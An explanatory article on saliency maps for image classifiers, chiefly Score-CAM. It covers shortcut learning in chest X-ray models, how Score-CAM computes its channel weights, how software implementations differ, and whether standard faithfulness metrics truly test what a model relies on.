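# Saliency maps as evidence of what a vision model uses: Score-CAM and the limits of auditing for shortcuts

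## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean for a model to use part of an image?

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by its importance to a model's output. Software usually overlays the scores on the image, with red for high and blue for low, so a person can quickly see which regions scored highest. Doctors, engineers and auditors use these maps to check image models that are far too large to inspect number by number. They typically worry that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, such as by relying on a watermark or a background instead of the object, and they often treat the maps as proof that it does or doesn't.

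### From pixels to a class score

Most of the models in question are image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and return one number for each class, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers train a classifier on many labelled images. The training program compares the model's output with the label and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The labels don't show which part of the image justifies them.

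Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, a design that Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, described as dominant in various computer vision tasks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image and records how well each filter matches the local pattern at each position. One filter may respond to vertical edges, another to bright spots. Each filter's output is one channel of the layer, and the channel's grid of values for an image is its activation map. Later layers apply their own filters to the activation maps of earlier ones, so their channels respond to larger and more complicated patterns, while the grids get coarser. A common network for X-rays starts with an image of 224 by 224 pixels and ends with grids of 7 by 7, with one cell for every block of 32 by 32 pixels.

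The last layer combines all this into a score for each class. The score is first a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The choice between logits and probabilities matters because a large change in a logit can barely change the probability. With logits of 8 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is 0.9997. If the pneumonia logit falls to 5, the probability is still 0.993.

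Training also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the images come in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. If developers change only the seed, they get a different model, which may be about as accurate but respond differently to some detail of the image.

### How the maps come about

Saliency methods fall roughly into three families. Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change for a tiny change in each pixel, for all pixels at once. Masking methods cover part of the image, run the model again and record how the score changes. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) lets readers try this with a black box on a photograph of a cat. Masking is slow because every covered patch needs a new run, and the results depend on the patch size. With smaller boxes, the method no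 longer picked out a watermark in the corner, since no single box hid enough of it. The third family, class activation maps (CAMs), are weighted sums of a layer's activation maps, with one weight for each channel. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out this shared form and the different ways of choosing the weights. Grad-CAM takes them from gradients, while Score-CAM takes them from the class score that the model gives when each channel's map masks the image, so the families overlap.

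### Three meanings of "attention"

People often describe a heat map by saying that the model "attends to" the red region. In the literal, human sense, attending to part of a scene means selecting it for closer processing, usually by looking at it, and an eye tracker can record where the gaze rested. The term "saliency map" comes from vision research, where it named a hypothesised map in the brain that helps steer this selection.

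"Attention" also has a technical meaning. A transformer, the design behind language models and many newer image models, splits its input into pieces, such as words or square patches of an image. It then computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each piece contributes to the next layer's version of the others. Changing these weights changes what the next layer receives, but researchers have disagreed about whether the weights explain the final output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts this dispute over text models. Jain and Wallace (2019) shuffled the weights and found many arrangements that gave similar outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that such experiments were not enough to rule attention out as an explanation, and the dispute was still going in 2023.

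An ordinary convolutional network applies each filter with the same weights at every position in the image, lungs and corners alike, so a heat map over it does not show gaze or attention weights. The heat map is computed afterwards, from outside the network, and deleting it would not change the model's output. Li and colleagues use "attention" in a looser sense when they write that activation maps provide information about "spatial attention". Engineers do sometimes add attention modules to convolutional networks, but a Grad-CAM or Score-CAM map does not display those modules' weights.

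So the third use is a figure of speech, and it is harmless until someone draws a conclusion from it. *EpistoNet*, a study of COVID-19 detection on chest X-rays, says of one Grad-CAM map that "it is obvious that our model is focusing on lung opacities". The map had high values over cloudy areas of the lung, but it is not obvious from the map whether the model's answer depended on those areas.

### Cues, shortcuts and reliance

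A cue is any property of an image that a model could use to predict the label, such as the shape of a shadow on the lung or a letter in the corner. Some cues don't occupy a separate region of the image. Google PAIR present a cat-and-dog classifier that relied on the animal's colour. Its saliency maps highlighted the face and body, the same regions a person would hope to see highlighted.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the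 shapes appeared in other positions, because it had classified the images by location. Accuracy on images with the original layout could not have revealed this, since a network that used shape would also have done well on them.

The meaning of "shortcut" varies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves it for cases where a model bases its decisions on a misleading pattern, and calls the pattern in the data a "spurious correlation". If "shortcut" instead means the cue itself, the data can contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. "Reliance" then means how much the model's output changes when someone adds, removes or alters a cue and keeps everything else the same. The faithfulness of a saliency map is how closely it matches the model's actual reliance.

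Suppose a hospital group trains a network to detect pneumonia on 10,000 chest X-rays, half of them positive. One of its hospitals treats the sickest patients, and technicians there put a small metal tag in the upper left corner of the image. As a result, 80% of the positive images have a tag and only 5% of the negative ones do. A rule based only on the tag would classify 87.5% of the training images correctly. At a hospital that uses no tags, the same rule would miss every case of pneumonia.

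The example simplifies a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

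### Three claims behind one heat map

Take a single X-ray from the invented hospital group, with a tag in the corner and a pneumonia score of 0.91. An auditor computes a saliency map, and the corner glows red. People may take this picture as support for any of three claims:

- Highlighting: the map is high over the tag.
- Reliance: the model's output would change if the tag changed.
- Learning: in training, the model came to treat the tag as informative about pneumonia.

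Each of these can be true while the next one down is false. Suppose the auditor paints over the tag with the surrounding dark grey and the score stays at 0.91. The map has then given a false alarm by highlighting a cue that the model doesn't rely on, at least for this image. A metal tag is bright and has sharp edges, and some saliency methods seem to highlight such features almost regardless of the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that saliency maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses only the image and no model. They tested Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. None of these is a CAM method, so the finding may not apply to Score-CAM.

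Now suppose the auditor tests a different model, whose training images contained no tags, and the score does move, from 0.91 to 0.80. This model relies on the tag in the sense defined above, even though it cannot have learned anything about tags. The score changed only because the tag, an unfamiliar bright object in the corner, disturbed filters trained on ribs and lungs.

Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with a translucent watermark. Across 25 networks (five random starts on each of five data splits), the average AUC was 0.898 on clean images, 0.871 when half the images of each animal had the watermark, and 0.847 when 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. All five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in these networks too, although it had never appeared in their training data. In other networks,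 trained on data where the watermark was correlated with dogs, AUC fell much further, from 0.923 to 0.790, when the watermark appeared equally often on both animals. Only a comparison between the differently trained networks revealed what the second group had learned.

In an awkward intermediate case, tags are equally common on positive and negative images, but each one covers a bit of the patient. The tag alone doesn't predict pneumonia, but a good model may still use it to separate the tag's brightness from the body's. Statisticians call such a cue a suppressor. Changing the tag would change the score, and the model would have learned something about tags, but there would be no shortcut to remove.

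The inferences also fail in the other direction. A model may have learned the shortcut thoroughly and still give a patient with plainly infected lungs a score of 0.99, with or without the tag. It may also respond to the tag's absence, which leaves nothing in the corner to highlight. Google PAIR trained a classifier with watermarks on half of its cat photographs. The classifier mislabelled many unmarked cats as dogs, probably because the watermark was missing, but very few of the gradient maps highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR acknowledges that some of those errors may have come from poor training instead.

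Showing that a model relies on a highlighted region requires changing the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, after their maps kept highlighting laterality markers, the small labels that distinguish a patient's left from right. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. A marker of the kind more common on positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Because pasting almost anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, they also swapped random patches of the same size as a control, which changed the output significantly less. The direction of the change matched the pairing of markers and labels in the training data, which is stronger evidence that the network learned that pairing than a drop in the score alone would be. This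 evidence doesn't depend on which saliency method produced the maps.

In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues show heat maps that highlight a metal token. These maps come from a separate network that they trained to name the hospital, not from the pneumonia network. Geirhos and colleagues conflate the two networks when they describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify hospitals, for example by the token.

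Good evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an image came from was provided by another experiment. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the rate of pneumonia at each institution. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This establishes reliance on the hospital, which is a different cue from the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in the hospital network's final grid were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network could therefore have identified the hospital from almost any part of the image, and covering the token might have made no difference.

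## How does Score-CAM compute its map?

CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM share one formula for the weighted sum of a layer's activation maps:

L = ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here Aₖ is the activation map of channel k, wₖ is that channel's weight for the class in question, and n is the number of channels. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

### The weights in CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

CAM takes its weights from the network itself. It works only for networks that average each activation map of the last convolutional layer into a single number and then compute each class's logit as a weighted sum of those averages. CAM reuses the weights from that sum:

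wₖ = the weight that connects the average of Aₖ to the logit of the class

Before the ReLU, the average of the map's cells therefore equals the logit, apart from a constant term, so CAM divides the logit among the grid cells. The original CAM had no ReLU, as Li, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *FD-CAM*, so its maps could also contain negative values.

Many networks have several layers after the last convolution, which leaves no single set of weights to reuse. Grad-CAM uses gradients instead:

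wₖ = the average of ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all cells (i, j)

Y is the class score, and ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which Y changes with the activation in cell (i, j). If the network is one that CAM can handle and Y is the logit, these weights are CAM's weights divided by the number of cells, so the two maps look the same after software rescales them for display.

Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed the third set of weights in *Score-CAM*, a paper for a computer vision workshop in 2020:

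wₖ = f(X ∘ Hₖ) − f(X₀)

Here f is the class score, X is the image, and Hₖ is channel k's activation map, enlarged to the size of the image and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The circle means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and X₀ is a baseline image, usually a blank one. The weight is the class score when only the parts of the image that channel k responds to are visible, minus the baseline's score. The published algorithm then applies a softmax to these weights, which changes the map more than a reader of the paper would expect.

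### The complaints about gradients

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning gradients. The first is saturation. When the output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that matters. In the earlier example with logits of 8 and 0, the gradient of the probability is about 0.0003. The ReLU functions in a network also have a slope of 0 whenever their input is negative. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes gradients noisy, but the noisy maps they cite show pixel gradients, not Grad-CAM's channel weights.

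Grad-CAM probably suffers little when the probability levels off, because this shrinks the weights of all channels by the same factor, and rescaling the map for display undoes that. ReLUs in their flat region are more of a problem, because they can remove the gradient for some channels and not others.

The other complaint is what Wang and colleagues call false confidence, where a channel has a high Grad-CAM weight but its region adds little to the class score. They masked one image with each of three activation maps. The map over the head had the highest Grad-CAM weight (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021 for the other two), but masking the image with it raised the class score the least.

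This is a single example, and the quantities it compares aren't directly comparable. A channel adds its weight times its activation to a Grad-CAM map, so a channel with a low weight can still dominate the map if its activations are large. Masking rescales every channel to the same range, which discards that difference in size. The example also assumes that the masked image's score is the correct measure of importance. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change inside the network, while masking measures the effect of a drastic change to the image, so the two can disagree. The example can't establish which is closer to the model's actual reliance.

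### The algorithm step by step

Score-CAM needs an image, a class, a layer and a baseline image. Algorithm 1 in the paper then goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the model and save the layer's activation maps.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, usually by interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.
3. Rescale each enlarged map by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. It now runs from 0 to 1.
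4. Multiply the image by each rescaled map, which gives one masked image per channel.
5. Run the model once on each masked image, and subtract the baseline image's class score from the result.
6. Apply a softmax over the channels: raise e to the power of each channel's result from step 5, then divide by the sum of these values over all channels. The weights now add up to 1.
7. Multiply each original activation map by its weight, add them up and apply ReLU.

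Much of the confusion about Score-CAM comes from mixing up the softmax in step 6, which is taken over channels for one class, with the softmax at the end of a classifier, which is taken over classes for one image.

Step 4 removes pixels by setting them to 0, and the colour this produces depends on how the images were prepared. Wang and colleagues subtracted the dataset's average colour, as most software does, so 0 stands for a dull grey. Some later descriptions, such as the one in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023), specify a black baseline.

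### An example with three channels

Suppose a layer has only three channels, each with a grid of 2 by 2 cells:

| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If we ignore the blending between cells, channel 1's mask keeps the top left quarter of the image, dims the top right to a quarter of its strength and hides the bottom half. Channel 2's mask keeps the bottom right, dims the bottom left to a third of its strength and hides the top half. Channel 3's mask hides only the bottom right.

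The model runs on the three masked images, and their logits exceed the baseline's by 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, which add up to 11.76. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The top left cell of the map is then 0.63 × 4 + 0.14 × 0 + 0.23 × 2, which is 2.98. The top right is 1.09, the bottom left 0.60 and the bottom right 0.42.

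If the software uses probabilities instead of logits, and these are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.20, the same softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.26 and 0.30, and the cells become 2.38, 1.04, 0.85 and 0.77. The channels rank in the same order, but the map is flatter. Its highest cell is about three times its lowest, compared with seven times for the logits. If a metal tag sits in the bottom right quarter, its map share (the fraction of the map's total value that falls on it) rises from 8% to 15%.

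### What the softmax over channels does

Subtracting the baseline score has no effect on the weights. If the baseline's logit is 1.5, the three masked images have logits of 3.5, 2.0 and 2.5. A softmax over these gives 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23, the same weights as when the baseline is subtracted first. Subtracting the same number from every score divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out in the softmax. *Poly-CAM* (2022) lists black, grey and blurred baselines from earlier work, but under Algorithm 1 the choice matters only if it also changes what fills the hidden parts of the image.

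The softmax also makes every weight positive. Suppose channel 2's masked image scores 2 below the baseline. Without the softmax, the channel's weight would be −2, the bottom right cell would come to −6, and the ReLU would set it to 0. With the softmax, the weight is 0.013, and the channel still adds a little to that cell. Wang and colleagues say they apply the final ReLU because they are only interested in features with a positive influence on the class. But in many standard networks it does nothing, because the layer's activations have already passed through a ReLU, and a sum of non-negative maps with positive weights can't be negative. In these networks, the map can't separate regions that support the class from regions that count against it, and can only make the latter fainter.

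When the scores are probabilities, the softmax also limits how much the channels' weights can differ. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so no channel's weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another's. In a layer with 512 channels, no channel can have more than about 0.5% of the total weight. The result must be close to a plain average of the activation maps, which would be the same for every class. If a class's probability stays below 0.01 in all the masked images, the weights differ by at most about 1%. An auditor who asks for the "pneumonia" map would then see where the layer is active, whatever the class.

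Logits have no such limit, and they can cause the opposite problem. If one channel's masked image has a logit 10 higher than all 511 others, that channel gets 98% of the weight, and the map is nearly identical to that channel's activation map. The scale of the logits also affects the map. Doubling the gains in the example to 4.0, 1.0 and 2.0 reduces the map share of the bottom right cell from 8% to 2.5%. Two models could rank the masked images identically and still have different maps because one produces larger logits, which seriously complicates comparing map shares between models.

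### Logits or probabilities?

The paper isn't consistent about which score to use. Algorithm 1 uses the logit, but in section 3.2 Wang and colleagues call the weight a "post-softmax value", which could mean the class probability or the output of the softmax over channels. The choice changed their map for "cat" in a picture with a dog and a cat. The map highlighted both animals with pre-softmax scores and separated them well with post-softmax scores.

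In the FD-CAM study, Li and colleagues found that Score-CAM separated such classes poorly. In their example image, the model gave "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%. They suggest that masking hardly changes a score that is already so low. The limit on probability-based weights would also cause poor separation, although masks that hide the dog may raise the cat's probability well above 0.68%.

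Later papers describe Score-CAM's channel weights differently. *Poly-CAM* gives the weight as a change in the softmax output. The supernova paper and *Cluster-CAM* (2023) give it as the plain difference in scores, with no softmax over channels. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies Score-CAM to voice recordings, uses the class probability. *Cluster-CAM* also allows the input image as the baseline. Without a softmax over channels, that baseline would give a negative weight to every channel whose mask lowers the score, and the final ReLU could then set most of the map to zero.

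Software differs as well. The Wang and colleagues code repository links to several versions by other developers, and four of them compute the weights in these ways:

- TorchCAM uses the model's raw outputs and a softmax over channels. In Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, the program subtracts the score of the unmasked image instead of a baseline's, which makes no difference because the subtraction cancels out.
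- pytorch-grad-cam also applies a softmax over channels, without subtracting anything. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* has users select a class with a function that takes the model's output for that class, so the scores are logits unless the model itself ends in a softmax.
- tf-keras-vis converts the outputs to class probabilities and uses these directly as weights.
- InterpretDL does the same. Its developers have also disabled the final ReLU.

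With the invented scores from the example, the map share of the bottom right cell would be:

| Software | Weights | Map share |
|---|---|---|
| TorchCAM and pytorch-grad-cam, model outputs logits | 0.63, 0.14, 0.23 | 8% |
| TorchCAM and pytorch-grad-cam, model outputs probabilities | 0.45, 0.26, 0.30 | 15% |
| tf-keras-vis and InterpretDL | 0.60, 0.05, 0.20 | 3% |

So the choice of software alone could change a tag's reported share by a factor of more than four. None of the four programs gives a channel a negative weight, so a channel that lowers the score can still add to the map.

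tf-keras-vis has an extra trap. Its documentation recommends removing a model's final softmax before making most kinds of map, but tf-keras-vis exempts Score-CAM from this advice. Since the Score-CAM code applies its own softmax over classes, a model that already ends in one has its scores converted twice. With two classes, the second conversion squeezes probabilities between 0 and 1 into the range from 0.27 to 0.73. The largest possible weight is then e times the smallest, so the flattening returns even without a softmax over channels.

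### One run per channel

Score-CAM is slow because it runs the model once for the original image and once more for each channel. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels in ResNet-18, a small and common network, and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Grad-CAM needs one forward run and one backward run, however many channels there are.

In *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021), Score-CAM took an average of 2.46 seconds per image on one graphics card, and Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds. TorchCAM's developers tested both methods with ResNet-18 on a laptop. Score-CAM took 305 milliseconds on the graphics card and 6.8 seconds on the main processor, while Grad-CAM took 3.7 milliseconds and 0.04 seconds. At the *Group-CAM* speeds, mapping the invented hospital group's 10,000 X-rays for one model would take nearly seven hours with Score-CAM and five minutes with Grad-CAM. That is manageable for a single audit,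 but the time adds up when an auditor compares dozens of trained models, and it makes relying on a handful of example images more tempting.

Some versions save time by using fewer masks. Faster Score-CAM, an option in tf-keras-vis, keeps only the channels whose activations vary most across the grid. It may leave out a channel for a small shortcut such as the tag, because a channel that responds in one cell out of 49 varies less than an equally strong channel that responds in half of them. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the channels into 32 groups, which cuts the time to 0.09 seconds. However, they weight the channels within each group using gradients, which Score-CAM was designed to avoid.

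### Resolution and the choice of layer

A Score-CAM map has no more detail than the layer it comes from, and its smooth outlines come from interpolation. On a 7 by 7 grid, a tag 20 pixels wide is narrower than one cell, so a red patch over it also covers whatever lies next to it.

The coarse grid also limits the masks. Any mask that shows the tag must show the tissue in the same cell, and interpolation reveals some of the neighbouring cells. Score-CAM therefore scores the tag together with its surroundings. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so a cell's activation also depends on pixels well outside its block, and cells correspond only approximately to image regions.

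Score-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Wang and colleagues prefer the last because the network's feature extraction ends there. An earlier layer gives a sharper map, but the added detail may only show the image's edges more clearly. By default, TorchCAM uses the last convolutional layer whose output still has a spatial grid, and tf-keras-vis looks for the last convolutional layer. A published map is hard to interpret or reproduce if readers don't know which layer it came from.

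### What the masks measure

Rescaling gives every channel a mask of full contrast, however little its activations vary. If a channel has an activation of 0.50 in three cells and 0.51 in the fourth, its mask is 0 in the first three and 1 in the last, so a difference of 0.01 hides three quarters of the image. If the remaining quarter contains the pneumonia, the channel gets a high weight. Step 7 then adds the channel's original activation map, which is almost uniform and so raises every cell by nearly the same amount. Software that subtracts the map's lowest value before display removes this nearly uniform increase from the picture, but a map share computed from the raw values would include it.

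If a channel is constant, the rescaling divides zero by zero and produces an invalid number, and the softmax then makes every channel's weight invalid. To avoid this, tf-keras-vis adds a tiny constant to the divisor, and InterpretDL leaves such channels unscaled.

A more basic limitation is that Score-CAM uses channel k only to mask the image. The masked image passes through the whole network, and all the channels contribute to its score, so the procedure never tests whether the class score depends on channel k. Suppose channel k responds to metal, and the later layers don't use it to compute the pneumonia score. If the patient's pneumonia lies close to the tag, the mask may reveal both. The score will be high because of the pneumonia, and channel k will get a high weight even though its activation map peaks over the tag.

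Ablation-CAM, an alternative described in *Cluster-CAM*, tests the channel directly by setting its activation map to zero inside the network and measuring how far the score drops. But Li and colleagues observe that several channels often respond to similar features, so removing one may change the score little because the others still carry the information. Their FD-CAM method switches groups of similar channels off and on together, then combines the resulting scores with Grad-CAM's weights.

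Score-CAM also measures a region's effect mostly in isolation, which can differ from its effect in the full image. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.91, which falls to 0.60 when someone paints over the tag. The tag alone, on a grey background, scores only 0.10, because the model responds to it only in combination with lungs. The model relies on the tag, but a mask that shows little besides the tag gets a low score. *Poly-CAM* proposes weights that measure the drop in score when a mask hides the region, and others that add this drop to the usual gain.

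Finally, the masked images are unlike any in the training data. A masked X-ray may be a single bright patch that fades into flat grey, and the model's score may depend more on how unusual the image is than on the patch, as with the unfamiliar tag in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues warn that sharp boundaries between hidden and visible areas have unintended effects, and they fill the hidden areas with a heavily blurred copy of the image. Score-CAM's masks fade gradually, which should soften the boundaries. Blurring avoids large blank areas, but the training data still wouldn't normally include a blurred X-ray with one sharp patch.

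### Variants and vision transformers

Two variants are meant to make Score-CAM's weights more stable by averaging over several versions of each mask. SS-CAM adds random noise to the mask, and IS-CAM applies the mask at a series of strengths. By default, Fernandez's code uses 35 noisy versions per channel for SS-CAM and 10 strengths for IS-CAM, which multiplies an already large amount of computation. In that code, both variants still end with a softmax over channels, so their weights are also always positive.

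Vision transformers represent each image patch as a list of numbers. Their later layers usually have no convolutional activation maps, but software can arrange the patches in a grid and treat each position in the list as a channel. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the package that contains pytorch-grad-cam, reports that it has been tested on many vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. A common size of transformer uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 768 numbers per patch. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives a grid of 14 by 14 and requires 768 masked runs, one for each channel.

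The formula is the same for a transformer, but the activations can be negative, so the final ReLU does remove parts of the map. With positive weights, it removes regions because their activations are negative, not because they lower the class score. The attention layers also mix information between distant patches, so by the last layer the activations at the tag's position may carry information about the lungs, and vice versa.

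## Do the standard tests show that Score-CAM's maps are faithful?

A Score-CAM map can differ from the model's actual reliance in several ways, but the algorithm alone doesn't reveal how often or how badly this happens. Wang and colleagues tested their maps on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on every numerical test:

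| Test | Better if | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | lower | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average increase | higher | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Map share inside the object's box | higher | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

### What the numbers measure

To compute the average drop, Wang and colleagues masked 2,000 random images with their own saliency maps, muting half of the pixels in each. If Y is the class score for the full image and O is the score for the masked one, the drop for that image is:

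max(0, Y − O) / Y × 100

The average drop is the mean drop over all images. The average increase is the percentage of images for which O is higher than Y. This can happen when the mask hides something that counted against the class. Suppose the pneumonia score of one X-ray falls from 0.90 to 0.60 under its mask, and the score of another rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The drops are 33% and 0%, so the average drop is about 17% and the average increase is 50%.

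Insertion and deletion use the map only to rank the pixels. For deletion, the program removes the highest-ranked 1% of pixels, runs the model, removes the next 1%, and so on until nothing is left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability, so a low score means the probability fell quickly. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a high score means the probability rose quickly. Wang and colleagues again averaged the scores over 2,000 images.

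The box measure is the share of a map's total saliency that falls inside the rectangle annotators drew around the object. For this test, Wang and colleagues chose 500 images in which the class had a single box and the object filled no more than half of the picture. A uniform map would score the fraction of the image that the box covers.

### Average drop and how Score-CAM picks its weights

A map does well on average drop if the class score stays high when the image is masked with that map. Score-CAM sets its channel weights by the same criterion, applied to one activation map at a time, and Grad-CAM doesn't. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM on this metric therefore mostly confirms that it does what it was designed to do. The lead can't show that the score under masking is the right measure of importance, which is where the two methods differ.

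Average drop also doesn't penalize a map for highlighting regions that have no effect on the model's score, which matters for audits. Suppose, as in the earlier false alarm, that revealing the metal tag has no effect on the pneumonia score. A map that highlights both the lungs and the tag would then get the same average drop as one that highlights only the lungs.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates an extreme case of this weakness with "Fake-CAM", whose map is 1 everywhere except for one corner pixel, which is 0. The map contains no information about the model, but masking an image with it leaves the image almost intact. On VGG-16 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.51%. Score-CAM had 26.13% and 24.75%, and Grad-CAM had 66.42%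 and 5.92%.

Fake-CAM would not work as easily in Wang and colleagues' version of the test, because muting half of the pixels stops a map from revealing everything. Many other evaluations have no such limit, so a method can score better just by producing brighter maps. On ResNet-50, the average value of Score-CAM's maps was 42% of the maximum, compared with 22% for Grad-CAM's. Score-CAM's average drop was 8.61% and Grad-CAM's was 32.99%, but it is hard to say how much of that gap came from choosing better regions. Brightness can't be the whole explanation, though, because on VGG-16 Grad-CAM++ produced brighter maps than Score-CAM and still had a larger average drop.

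Poppi and colleagues proposed a score that combines average drop with a penalty for bright maps and a check of whether the map stays the same when recomputed from the masked image. The score is the harmonic mean of these three parts, so a poor result on any one part makes the score low. Fake-CAM scored close to 0. Score-CAM had the best score on four of six networks and Grad-CAM on the other two. Since the score includes average drop, Score-CAM keeps some of its built-in advantage.

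The combined score also has a loophole. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two. This map dims nearly the whole picture evenly, and a network can usually still recognise a dimmed picture. The map's average drop and combined score were comparable to those of real CAM methods.

Researchers still use these measures to compare new methods with Score-CAM. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), which combines Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps, reports average drop and increase along with insertion and deletion. *DD-CAM* (2026) includes average drop among six measures that it calls standard.

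### Insertion and deletion

Deletion is a fairer test of Score-CAM than insertion, because Score-CAM never measures the effect of removing a region from an otherwise complete image. Insertion is more like Score-CAM's own masking. Deletion is also closer to the definition of reliance.

The differences in deletion are small, though, and Wang and colleagues report no margin of error. When Poppi and colleagues repeated the comparison on VGG-16 with 25 times as many images, Grad-CAM++ had a better deletion score than Score-CAM, 8.82 against 9.52 on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all six of their networks, Score-CAM had the best deletion score on four and the best insertion score on five. However, insertion can also reward an uninformative map. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.70 on insertion and Grad-CAM only 19.56, even though almost all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and their order gives no information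 about the model. Fake-CAM did much worse than the real methods on deletion, so an evaluation that reports only one of the two scores can mislead.

Both tests also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Wang and colleagues set them to 0 or 1 and acknowledge that every way of removing pixels has drawbacks. As with Score-CAM's masks, a network may react to the blank area itself as well as to the missing content. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the choice of replacement substantially changed how methods ranked on deletion. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method based on attention weights, got similar scores even though their maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion. Methods with similar deletion scores can therefore lead an auditor to different conclusions about the same scan.

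An alternative called ROAD replaces removed pixels with values blended from the surrounding pixels. It runs the test twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. A map scores well if the first order lowers the class score much more than the second. In Domeniconi and colleagues' experiments, ROAD gave low scores to all the uninformative maps they tried.

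However, ROAD, insertion and deletion depend only on the order in which a map ranks parts of the image, not on the map's values. In the earlier example with three channels, switching from logits to probabilities raised the share of the map in the tag's cell from 8% to 15%, but the four cells kept the same order. A deletion test that removed the cells one by one would have given both maps the same score. So even an excellent deletion score does not support a claim that a certain percentage of the map falls on the tag.

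Score-CAM has done fairly well in later comparisons, but its results are uneven. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the insertion and deletion results of CAM methods vary between networks and settings, with Score-CAM ahead of most others. *CASE* (2025) introduced another CAM method and measured how far the model's confidence fell after the highest-ranked pixels were removed. On VGG, the fall was significantly larger for Score-CAM than for CASE. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, CASE did not differ significantly from Score-CAM or Grad-CAM.

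*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure were all poor predictors of how useful saliency methods are to people in practice.

### The box measure rewards maps that lie on the object

The box measure doesn't use the model's output. A map scores well by lying on the object, but a faithful map lies there only if the model uses the object. Suppose the invented hospital group's network relies entirely on the metal tag. A faithful map would put all its value on the tag and score 0% for a box around the lungs, while an unfaithful map that covered the lungs would score close to 100%. An auditor who picks a saliency method by this measure would favour methods that hide the problem the auditor is looking for.

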